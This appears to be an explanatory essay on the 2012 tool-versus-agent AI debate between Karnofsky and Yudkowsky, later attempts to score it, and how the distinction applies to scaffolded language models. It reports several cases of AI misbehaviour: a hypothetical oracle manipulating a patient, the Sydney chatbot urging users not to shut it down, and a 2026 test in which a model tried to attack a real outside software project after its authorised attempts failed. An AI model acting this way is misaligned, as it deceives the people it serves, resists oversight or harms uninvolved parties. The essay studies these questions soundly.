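# Ben West's 2023 question: can the 2012 "tool AI" versus "agent AI" prediction be scored?

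## What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012

Tool AI and agent AI are two ways an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, might operate. A tool AI works out which action would score best by some measure and reports it to a person. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Holden Karnofsky drew the distinction in this form in May 2012 and argued that people should expect AGI to work as a tool unless they had a reason to think otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the argument a month later. In April 2023, Ben West asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site, whether anyone could now say who had been right.

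Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher. GiveWell (2010) had written on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. Karnofsky explained the reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted to the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

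As Karnofsky understood it, the Institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the system tries to maximize. The AGI would be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit its function, and nobody could stop it. The function therefore had to be "Friendly", in reasonable harmony with what people want, and the Institute wanted to develop a theory of how to write one. Karnofsky thought this hopeless as a safety plan. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also questioned why an AGI would have a utility function and act on it at all. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and thought this objection was wrong, but conceded that the Institute had not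 clearly answered it in writing.

### The Google Maps picture

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program drives the car, and it has no overall quantity to maximise that would give it a reason to trick anyone. (Gwern Branwen's later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the passage in order to argue the other side.)

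Karnofsky then reduced the difference to two sets of two-step instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also scored well, while the agent executes A. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post from later that month, gave the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans before either is carried out.

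Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from oracle AI, which is confined to answering questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a hostile AI locked in a box or an AI with a utility function carefully designed to make answering helpfully its goal. Both kinds of oracle have goals, whereas his tool was supposed to have none and so would not need to be confined or made friendly. This distinction was less firm than it sounds, because a year earlier he had described the same imagined system as a form of oracle.

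### The argument for expecting a tool

Karnofsky argued mainly from a generalisation about software, that practically every program written so far could run as a tool and usually did. His examples included Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka, and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had acted as an agent on television, but its operators could just as easily have it list its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Such software was also becoming better than people in one new domain after another, and he saw no point at which the pattern should break.

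He also claimed that intelligence involves considering and scoring possible actions in steps separate from executing them. This can be called the separability claim. If programmers can isolate the scoring in the code, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report. He offered the claim as an intuition and said he was "not highly confident" of it.

From these he concluded that a tool-AGI is possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Neither half of the tool's instructions tells it to maximise anything in the world, so he considered it a category error to say the tool wants something. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. People could inspect its reasoning, test a proposed utility function on it before giving that function to any agent, and even ask it how to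 build a Friendly AI.

Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying and enhancing a human mind as a "black box". But he argued that on most of those routes nobody could install a Friendly utility function either, so they gave the Institute no advantage. He challenged its supporters to name a route on which designers could write the utility function by hand but could not make the system report what it would do instead of doing it.

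Karnofsky had heard three replies in earlier conversations. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this process must end in an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that few self-improving algorithms had improved explosively so far. A tool could also take part in a self-improvement loop that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produced a better tool. Any program able to improve itself in the relevant way could probably already serve as a powerful tool.

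Others worried that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why, and it might have a short list of safe actions, such as calls to a Google service. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked.

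The last reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky's answer, unlike his earlier ones, does not deny the forecast. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to do this would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, because it would only slow the project down, so the right precaution was security against such people. That may be a fair criticism of the Institute, but it does not fully defend the default claim, since competition could make agents the normal case whether or not Friendliness theory helps.

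### The pseudocode and Tallinn's doubts

Karnofsky had worked the idea out the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) consists of a phone call on 10 May and six weeks of emails. In the email of 18 May Karnofsky wrote out his "Google Maps AGI" as a short program. With the names changed and the bookkeeping simplified, it runs:

```
score = build_scoring_rule(what_the_user_asked)
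for each action in every_possible_action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns a request into a scoring rule, and Karnofsky wanted it to understand a speaker about as well as a person does. The loop predicts the result of each action, scores that prediction and keeps the action with the highest score. The last line opens an interface like the route map, where the user can break the plan into parts and see the forecast for each. Replacing `report` with `execute` turns the tool into an agent. Only `predict` needed to exceed what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky imagined that researchers would work out how the human brain turns data into predictions and run the same method on better hardware.

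Tallinn said that `predict` was what worried him. He and Karnofsky had defined the system as an AGI, so this one function had to contain nearly all of its intelligence, and he called it "a rug" that every potential problem was swept under. Karnofsky thought `predict` was just a calculation. People estimate the results of an action without performing it, and he did not see why a computer could not do the same.

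Tallinn also asked whether it was rather trivial to turn a tool into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that kept asking the tool for the best next step towards a goal and then took it. His example was a loop asking which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that this was "probably though not definitely" trivial. Tallinn then described rival groups, each under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner of such a tool could use it to design superweapons and win without ever letting it act. So by his account, a tool was safe only with a well-intentioned user, preferably one who accepted checks from other people.

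### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", grouping it again with the Oracles Karnofsky had tried to distinguish it from, and centered his argument on the pseudocode.

Yudkowsky's technical argument began with the loop over every possible action. Google Maps does not check every route, and no planner could do so for a serious problem. A standard method is A* search, which explores the most promising partial routes first. It ranks each one by *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance remaining. If *h* never overestimates, the method finds the shortest route. When that is too slow, programmers use weighted A*, which multiplies *h* by some number *w* greater than 1. This speeds up the search, but the route may be up to *w* times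 as long as the shortest one. The resulting route therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal.

Yudkowsky made the same point with the Rubik's Cube, where every move is perfectly predictable. He said mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position, although anyone can check what a given sequence of moves does. The gap between checking a solution and finding the best one would be far wider for open-ended problems. An AGI would at best return a good answer from among those its algorithms could easily generate, so even a user who had stated the goal correctly would not know what sort of plan to expect. The history also counted against Karnofsky's picture of a human predictor on faster hardware.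 People got to 20 moves by doing original research and writing new programs, and a planner that outdid them would need to do the same.

Yudkowsky then counted four components that the pseudocode names without explaining. He called them "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had said how they work:

- the part that grasps what the user wants;
- the model of the world that predicts consequences;
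- the planner that finds a good action without trying them all;
- the part that explains the plan to the user.

Yudkowsky spent most effort on the system's explanation of its advice, because Karnofsky's safety case depends on it. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn, the true answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein folds as promised. After enough answers that they have to take on faith, he argued, the designers will want the system to score its answers partly on intelligibility. The system is then choosing its explanations by their effect on the listener.

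A commenter, Viliam_Bur, gave an example of where this can lead. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is none, that death is certain and near, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will read this and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the forecast of death come true. If the designers reward accurate forecasts, this answer scores well. If they reward good outcomes, the system may tell the patient a falsehood that leads to what it classes as a good result. If they reward the patient's happiness, it has an incentive to steer the patient towards drugs.

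Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. The example also does not quite fit the program Karnofsky wrote down, in which `report` was a fixed display that nobody had tuned to change the reader's behaviour. It would apply if a fixed display cannot convey a superhuman plan, or if `predict` includes the reader's reaction to the report when it ranks the options. The underlying technical disagreement between the two men is whether a tool can explain its plans without optimising its explanations, and neither had a worked design to settle it.

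Yudkowsky offered other examples from the history of software. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up asking permission. A car adjusts its fuel mix and stability control by itself, factory robots move without first suggesting the motion to a worker, and high-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that people think of software as something that advises them because that is the part they see, and that programmers weigh the drawbacks of human input against its benefits and more often than not leave the human out. These examples weaken the claim that software *usually* runs as a tool more than the claim that it *can*, since a trading program could print its orders for a person to approve, though it would then be useless for its purpose.

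He also denied that the Institute had been negligent. The AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not come up with tools as the obvious answer, he said, and neither had the heads of the AGI projects of the day. (A commenter objected that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did think tools were the most likely approach.) He rejected the idea that tools would make the Institute's specialists redundant, because the builders of either a tool or an agent would need a predictive model of the world and a way to identify "the user" within it. He compared thinking that each needed different experts to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. Giving up self-modification would remove only one part of the work.

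### The exchange in the comments

In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky tried to make the proposal precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives a program of length *n* bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ so simple explanations count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but it is fully specified. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy but contain no code for carrying anything out. A fixed procedure would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would inspect the result, adjust the goal until the plan looked safe and desirable, and implement it by other means. After enough good plans, he added, "more automation may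 be called for".

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI cannot represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. Its hypotheses are programs that predict the next bit of sensory input. One might model the world as atoms and another as cellular automata, and the user cannot tell which part of either program represents, say, a patient. So AIXI can maximise some feature of its own input but nothing in the world. He described a toy version of the problem as unsolved. The task is to specify, with unlimited computing power, a system that pursues a simple external goal in a simple simulated universe while remaining free to discover how that universe works.

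Yudkowsky also saw a problem with printing the plan. AIXI's plans are "naked motor outputs", and putting them into words requires working out what people will understand. People who ask about a plan's effects want to hear about the effects they care about. Yudkowsky imagined two ways of rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that has no information that music matters may leave the loss out of its report, and listing every physical consequence would take forever. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had made AIXI sound too opaque, because one could feed it all of Wikipedia and read the future versions it predicts under a given plan.

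Karnofsky said that he had used AIXI only for its precision, and that ordinary developers had met and solved both problems many times. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and does internal calculations he would not understand, yet makes good predictions about real roads and displays them in a way that lets him judge them. He argued that building something, looking at its output and revising it had been easier, faster and safer than proving a program safe in advance, and he asked why AGI should reverse that.

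Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a class of precedents, declares that AGI belongs to it and predicts accordingly. The economist Robin Hanson had chosen the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had chosen technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate, and Karnofsky had chosen advice-giving software. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would differ from Google Maps far more than one advice program differs from another, so he wanted to discuss particular designs. He pointed to the algorithm that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings, which blended 107 methods and made recommendations that are very hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for explaining them. One reader replied that declaring precedent uninformative about AGI is also a form of reference class tennis. Yudkowsky's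 complaint does show that a list of well-behaved programs cannot settle the matter, but not that the list is worthless as evidence, and he had used a list of his own.

### What each man predicted

Karnofsky's boldest forecast comes from the emails. On 22 June 2011, Tallinn told him that his argument required the first AGI to be overwhelmingly likely to resemble Google Maps. "I do think this," Karnofsky replied. He also made a prediction about human caution, saying that people connect such software to something that acts only when they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". Two days later, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability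 of all three claims being true together at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, so his figure is not an estimate of how likely the first AGI was to be a tool.

The 2012 post is milder. Karnofsky attached no probability to his "default picture", and it can give way to a good argument for expecting something else. He did not predict that nobody would build agents. In the procedures he described, people automated more once they had learned to trust the plans, and he expected a tool to gain autonomy in collecting data in the same gradual way. By the end of the AIXI exchange, he granted that developers might have to build AGI quite differently from ordinary programs. He set no date, although he had told Tallinn that at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades did not sound unreasonable. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he rated another forecast above all this, which was that people working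 with narrow AI systems, each good at one kind of task, would probably make the Institute's work irrelevant before any AGI existed.

Yudkowsky did not predict in his reply that the first AGI would be an agent. He left open that a planning oracle might be the best design, and he thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a smarter-than-human one that did not improve itself. He did say that, given any specification of a safe tool clear enough to examine, he could show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He also expected that keeping even parts of an AI understandable to its programmers would be very difficult, possibly 30% of the total difficulty of his own project, because "it doesn't happen naturally". On whether developers would prefer agents, he said only that leaving the human out was usually worthwhile with the software of 2012.

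## Ben West's 2023 post and what a fair score requires

West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, put his question on the EA Forum on 8 April and posted it to LessWrong as well. The post runs to a few short paragraphs, mostly in other people's words, and gives no verdict. (Any attribution of it to Ozzie Gooen, another author on the forum, is mistaken.)

West quoted Karnofsky's complaint that the Institute appeared to neglect the distinction between tool and agent AI, and his prediction that a tool-AGI is possible and ought to be the default picture. He credited Yudkowsky with two points "among others", that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously the way AGI should or will develop. He then quoted Gwern Branwen's thesis that AIs that only compute things for people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act and learn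 on their own, "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn reward. West asked whether anyone could say, eleven years on, how accurate these predictions were.

West gave two reasons for his interest in a comment a few minutes later. People on Twitter had been saying that nobody should trust Yudkowsky because he had made bad predictions, and West also wanted to know whether safety strategies that rely on AI being tool-like are promising. Judging a forecaster requires knowing what he said at the time and how sure he was, but judging a safety strategy requires knowing whether developers can build capable tools, what they give up to do it, and how much safer the result is. If every company built agents because agents earned more, Karnofsky's forecast would look bad, but a government willing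 to restrict agents might still find tools workable.

### What West's selection leaves out

The prediction West quoted from Karnofsky contains two claims. The first is that a tool-AGI is possible, and a single AGI that worked well while only reporting would prove it, whatever else developers built. The second is about what people should expect by default, and most of West's readers tried to score that one. The quotation omits Karnofsky's reasons, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reproduces at more length. One of them was that people could easily set up every application he knew of as a tool. This could remain true of AGI even if nearly everyone chose to run it as an agent, so his reasons could prove more accurate than his conclusion.

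Neither of the points West took from Yudkowsky is a forecast. "Nontrivial" describes how hard the design problem is, and "not obviously" is compatible with a future full of either tools or agents. Both points match headings in a reader's summary, posted under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that Yudkowsky endorsed, so West did not misrepresent him. But the reply had four main points, and West left out the one Yudkowsky called probably the most important, which was that comparing the safety of AI designs takes specialised skills and that some people should work on it full time. Counting tools and agents could not show whether he was right about that.

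Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not made much progress in stating precisely what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, though he had thought about it a good deal. That gain is the quantity that matters most for West's question about safety strategies.

Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the distinction in 2011, a year before the 2012 post that West understood to have introduced it. Karnofsky was bolder in the 2011 emails than in the post, so someone who scores only the prediction West quoted will be judging the more cautious version.

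### The verdicts of April 2023

OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, the month before. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Most people used such models by typing a question and reading the answer.

JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". He wrote that single AI systems had become useful for many more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected that much general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw. After rereading Karnofsky, though, he thought Karnofsky had argued only against the idea that AI must be an agent, and had predicted the world of 2023 fairly well. He still expected agents to come later.

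Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the phrase "extremely non-agentic" because language models predict what humans write, and humans are agents. He also pointed to Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried in many conversations to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Addison answered that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock but far less so than he would have expected of an AI that could pass the entrance exam for American law schools. The testing group ARC Evals seemed to have had to coax it into steps that even a rudimentary agent should have taken on its own. Addison and Habryka were judging much the same behaviour against different expectations. Under Karnofsky's definition, the test would have been whether the system carried out its chosen action. A chatbot that pleads with its user is hard to classify by that test, because the plea is only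 text but may be an attempt to get something done.

A commenter called RobertM thought the distinction "basically confused" and nearly irrelevant to safety. He thought the danger lay in plans good enough to steer the future towards a narrow target. If training produces a system that makes such plans better than people do, he argued, it hardly matters whether its makers also let it act, and he noted that people on the internet had been quick to add that ability themselves. He was not sure how to evaluate the predictions at all. His argument weakens the safety case for tools more than the forecast, because a distinction can be useless for safety and still accurately describe what companies build.

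Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave the firmest verdict. He thought it "pretty clear" that AI was heading by default towards the kind of agents MIRI had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate if they wanted to avoid building them. He also said what would change his mind. He would count himself as very wrong, and very surprised, if all of this held in five more years, which means April 2028:

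- the most AGI-like systems are still basically autocomplete;
- they cannot take a long series of actions, reading the result of each, with no human in the loop;
- they cannot learn online, that is, go on learning while in use;
- human coordination to slow progress towards agentic AGI had nothing to do with this.

This test is much easier to score than anything in the 2012 exchange, because it has a date and mostly describes things an observer can check. The last condition also makes clear that by a default Kokotajlo meant what happens if nobody organises to prevent it, so a treaty that kept AI tool-like would not have proved him wrong. But the test only covers how he could lose outright. If the leading systems of 2028 worked alone for days but did not learn from it, he would not have lost, but a critic could still say that they lacked something he had expected.

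One LessWrong user gave Karnofsky points for "sort of" foreseeing the boom in generative AI so early, but wrote that Gwern's prediction seemed to be winning in the end, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could for the economic value.

Addison mainly scored the prediction against the systems on sale in April 2023, while Kokotajlo scored it against where AI was heading. Karnofsky's claim was about AGI, which few people at the time believed already existed, so on a strict reading it was too early to score.

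### Karnofsky changes his mind

Another commenter, Buck, pointed out that Karnofsky's beliefs had changed a lot since 2012. By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how his views changed.

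Much of the change had to do with experts. Karnofsky had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments, and had guessed that they knew of strong objections but weren't bothering to state them. In 2011 he found that friends in technical fields often thought the tool idea intuitive, while none of the Institute's supporters could give him a good reason to expect agents. He came to think the tool-agent distinction might be the objection the experts had in mind.

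Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AGI, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But it drew a good deal of praise, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI systems' goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all.

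That is evidence about why experts had kept quiet, but it is only weak evidence about how AGI will work. His technical reason bears more directly on the prediction. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and about reinforcement learning. It seemed to him that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its output, and his tool had depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning. According to the Open Philanthropy document, he had recognised both possibilities earlier but had felt they were unlikely.

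On 15 May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed by email whether an AGI might learn by trial and error. Karnofsky thought this could work for chess, where a programmer can simulate the whole game, but that general intelligence would require a perfect simulation of the real world, which seemed infeasible. He added that the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs had been closer to "written by humans" than to "written by themselves". By 2016 he had stopped relying on this intuition, but he did not switch to predicting agents. He still saw potential in the tool approach, though he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

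This reflects well on Karnofsky's reasoning, but it cannot improve his 2012 forecast. It does limit how long we can hold him to that forecast.

### Putting a number on "default"

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, (*p* − *outcome*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Karnofsky attached no probability to his default picture, so a scorer has to supply one, and the score depends heavily on which one they choose.

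| Probability "default" stands for | Score if AGI works as a tool | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

A failed prediction made with 60% confidence is a little worse than a coin flip, while one made with 90% confidence is a serious error. The bottom row is plausible because it matches Tallinn's restatement of Karnofsky's view in 2011, although that figure also covered two further claims.

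Some forecasting contests average a person's score over the time each estimate stood. Suppose Karnofsky meant 90% from 2012 to 2016 and 50% for the next ten years. If the claim fails, his average penalty is (4 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) / 14, or about 0.41, half what it would be if he had stayed at 90% throughout. Both percentages are invented to illustrate how much the 2016 revision could matter if the score covers Karnofsky's estimates over time instead of only his 2012 post.

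A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten will average 0.09 over ten of them, with nine scores of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which would look terrible on its own. To judge Yudkowsky's forecasting, the Twitter critics who prompted West's post would need a long list of his predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. His 2012 reply adds hardly anything to such a list because it gives no odds on tools versus agents.

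Karnofsky may also have used "default" to assign a burden of proof rather than to state a probability. On this reading, people should picture AGI as a tool until somebody gave them a good reason not to. He complained in 2012 that the Institute had published practically nothing to explain why AGI would probably work only as an agent. Later events cannot refute a claim about the burden of proof, which depends on whether anyone had a good enough argument in 2012. By Karnofsky's own account, the argument that persuaded him came from reinforcement learning some years later. His emails to Tallinn contain an outright forecast, which favours reading "default" as a probability. He probably meant both, so a scorer should say which claim they are grading.

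### How the date changes the score

Karnofsky set no deadline, so the scorer also chooses when to look. Take two rival hypotheses, that AI develops as tools by default and that it develops as agents by default, and start with even odds. Suppose that what people saw in 2023, chatbots that answered questions, had a probability of 0.7 if the tool hypothesis was true and 0.3 if the agent hypothesis was true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and the tool hypothesis rises to 70%. Now suppose that the evidence of 2026 has the reverse likelihoods, 0.3 and 0.7. The odds return to

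(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1,

which is 50% again. Someone who scored the prediction in 2023 would have declared Karnofsky ahead, someone who used all the evidence in 2026 would call it a tie, and someone who looked only at 2026 would put the tool hypothesis at 30%.

These likelihoods are made up too, and the tie depends on them. People who expected agents may also have expected chatbots to come first, as Addison expected agents to come later. If so, the 2023 evidence should have a probability of perhaps 0.6 under the agent hypothesis. The tool hypothesis would then have reached only 54% in 2023, and the same 2026 evidence would lower it to 33%. Scoring the early years fairly therefore requires knowing what each side would have predicted for the years before AGI, and neither man said much about that in 2012. Later evidence arguably also deserves more weight, since the prediction concerns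 AGI and later systems are closer to it.

### A forecast with a date

Later in 2023, a different LessWrong discussion produced a forecast that had most of what Karnofsky's lacked. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that AI could not start to succeed at long tasks without also starting to want things, meaning that it would behave as if it had desires. He wrote that to imagine otherwise was to imagine a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". One commenter saw no reason to believe this and made a prediction against it.

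The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be human raters who did not know which was which, or language models that agreed with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that came true, the commenter was 85% confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The two figures imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.85, or about 60%, that a tool-like AI could write competitive novels by the deadline. If the first prediction failed, it would score 0.49 and the second would not be scored.

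The deadline has passed, and nobody seems to have run the comparison. The nearest evidence concerns shorter work. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports a test with eight short fantasy stories, in which readers on average identified the origin of only three. AI had written three of the four highest-rated stories, including the top one. The test's organiser still thought AI absolutely could not produce a better book than the fantasy novelist Robin Hobb, though a random novel from a bookstore is easier to beat than one of hers. Gwern was less impressed by the best entries in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, but he did not regret reading them and thought careful editing could make them good enough to reread. Neither result settles a claim about whole novels.

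Even a carefully specified bet can run into this kind of trouble. The blogger Scott Alexander had bet that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions, such as a fox wearing lipstick and a raven in stained glass. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he writes that he wanted a particular person to confirm an earlier result but could not reach them, so he let the bet run to its deadline and tested a newer model on 1 June 2025. He could do this because the bet had fixed descriptions and an end date.

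The second half of the novel forecast had a deeper problem. The commenter admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that this was almost the whole disagreement. That commenter compared asking what separates a tool from an agent to asking what separates living from non-living matter, and thought people were many scientific insights away from making precise predictions about it.

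The forecaster answered that a bet does not need a formal boundary. People could judge the outcome, and leave the bet unresolved if the answer was not obvious. For example, randomly chosen AI and alignment researchers could rate how much the system seemed to want things. The forecaster added that Soares evidently thought he could tell that GPT did not want things in the relevant sense, so he must have been basing that on something, and could presumably work out what it was.

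This reply works for the bet, since a panel's verdict would settle who pays if both sides accept the panel in advance. But it would not show that the panel was measuring a real property, and researchers who agree with Soares might rate the same system differently from those who don't. People in the discussion also already disagreed about the baseline. Someone else held that language models with suitable prompting and training did want things, especially inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it writes. If GPT-4 in a scaffold already counts as wanting things, a later system could want things too and still be "as tool-like as GPT-4".

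Another commenter proposed that a system is tool-like to the extent that nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and that a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to turn up a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets this criterion, and would still meet it if someone built it into a larger machine that pursues a goal in the world, but the larger machine would not. A panel, or anyone else scoring Karnofsky's prediction, would therefore need to know whether they were rating the calculator or the whole machine.

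## Whether the distinction fits language models

Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent start with the same step, in which the system calculates which action would maximise a chosen parameter. A language model has no such step. It takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Given a prompt, the probability of a whole answer is the product

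P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

The options a language model scores are fragments of words, and each score is how likely that fragment is to come next. The program has no loop like the one in Karnofsky's pseudocode, which listed the possible actions, forecast the result of each and kept the best. A model may write out three plans and compare them, but it produces the comparison in the same way as any other text.

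The maximising happens earlier, in training, where reinforcement learning makes text that earned reward more probable. Karnofsky's parameter was a setting that the user could choose and change, but reward shapes a model before anyone uses it and leaves tendencies that nobody can extract as a formula. So neither definition fits as written. The difference between reporting and executing is still real, but it lies mostly in the software around the model.

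On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold turns some of that text into action, roughly like this:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    text = model(history)
    if text contains a command:
        result = run(command)
        history = history + text + result
    else:
        return text
```

The instructions list the available commands, such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. When the model writes one, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history, so the model can use it in the next round. Someone who wants a tool can keep the same model and replace `run(command)` with a line that shows the command to a person and waits.

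### Four cases

A chatbot that gives someone a route is the closest case to Google Maps. The person still has to drive, so Karnofsky would surely have called the chatbot a tool. It might query a map service first, but he allowed for a few safe actions of that kind. Yet it meets only part of his definition, because a tool was also supposed to summarise its calculation. If the user asks why it chose the bridge rather than the tunnel, the model writes a plausible reason, which may not describe the computation that produced the route.

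A coding assistant whose edits need a person's approval is a tool as far as the edits go. In the rest of its work it is often an agent, since it may open files and run tests without asking and then decide what to change. Even for edits, it becomes something close to an agent if the programmer accepts two hundred of them in an afternoon without looking. Karnofsky expected people to stop reviewing steps that had proved reliable, so on his account a tool can become an agent with no change to the program.

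An assistant that books a trip and pays for it unaided is plainly an agent, but the traveller chose the destination and the budget. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people still set most of the goals of such systems, which are free only to choose sub-goals and plans. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees:

- representing the environment;
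- having goals;
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours;
- choosing between them;
- planning;
- learning from feedback;
- doing all this without outside control.

Karnofsky's definition depends almost entirely on the last of these. The word "agent" covers both the travel assistant, which has that independence for a few minutes and within a budget, and the AGI that worried the Singularity Institute, which would have it permanently, with a goal that nobody could revise.

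The hardest case is a team of AI agents that hands a finished proof to mathematicians. The team is a tool if the scorer looks only at the question it received and the report it returned. It is even a good tool, because the mathematicians can check the proof without trusting how the agents found it. But the agents also divide up the problem, run programs and discard failed attempts, and no person approves any of these steps. Whether the team counts as a tool or an agent depends on where the scorer draws the boundary, as it did with the calculator inside a larger machine.

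The boundary matters for safety too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a task that also ended in handing something over. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. When its authorised attempts failed, it tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt did no harm, but a person reviewing only the final answer would have been too late to stop it.

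### Taking away the power to act, and giving it back

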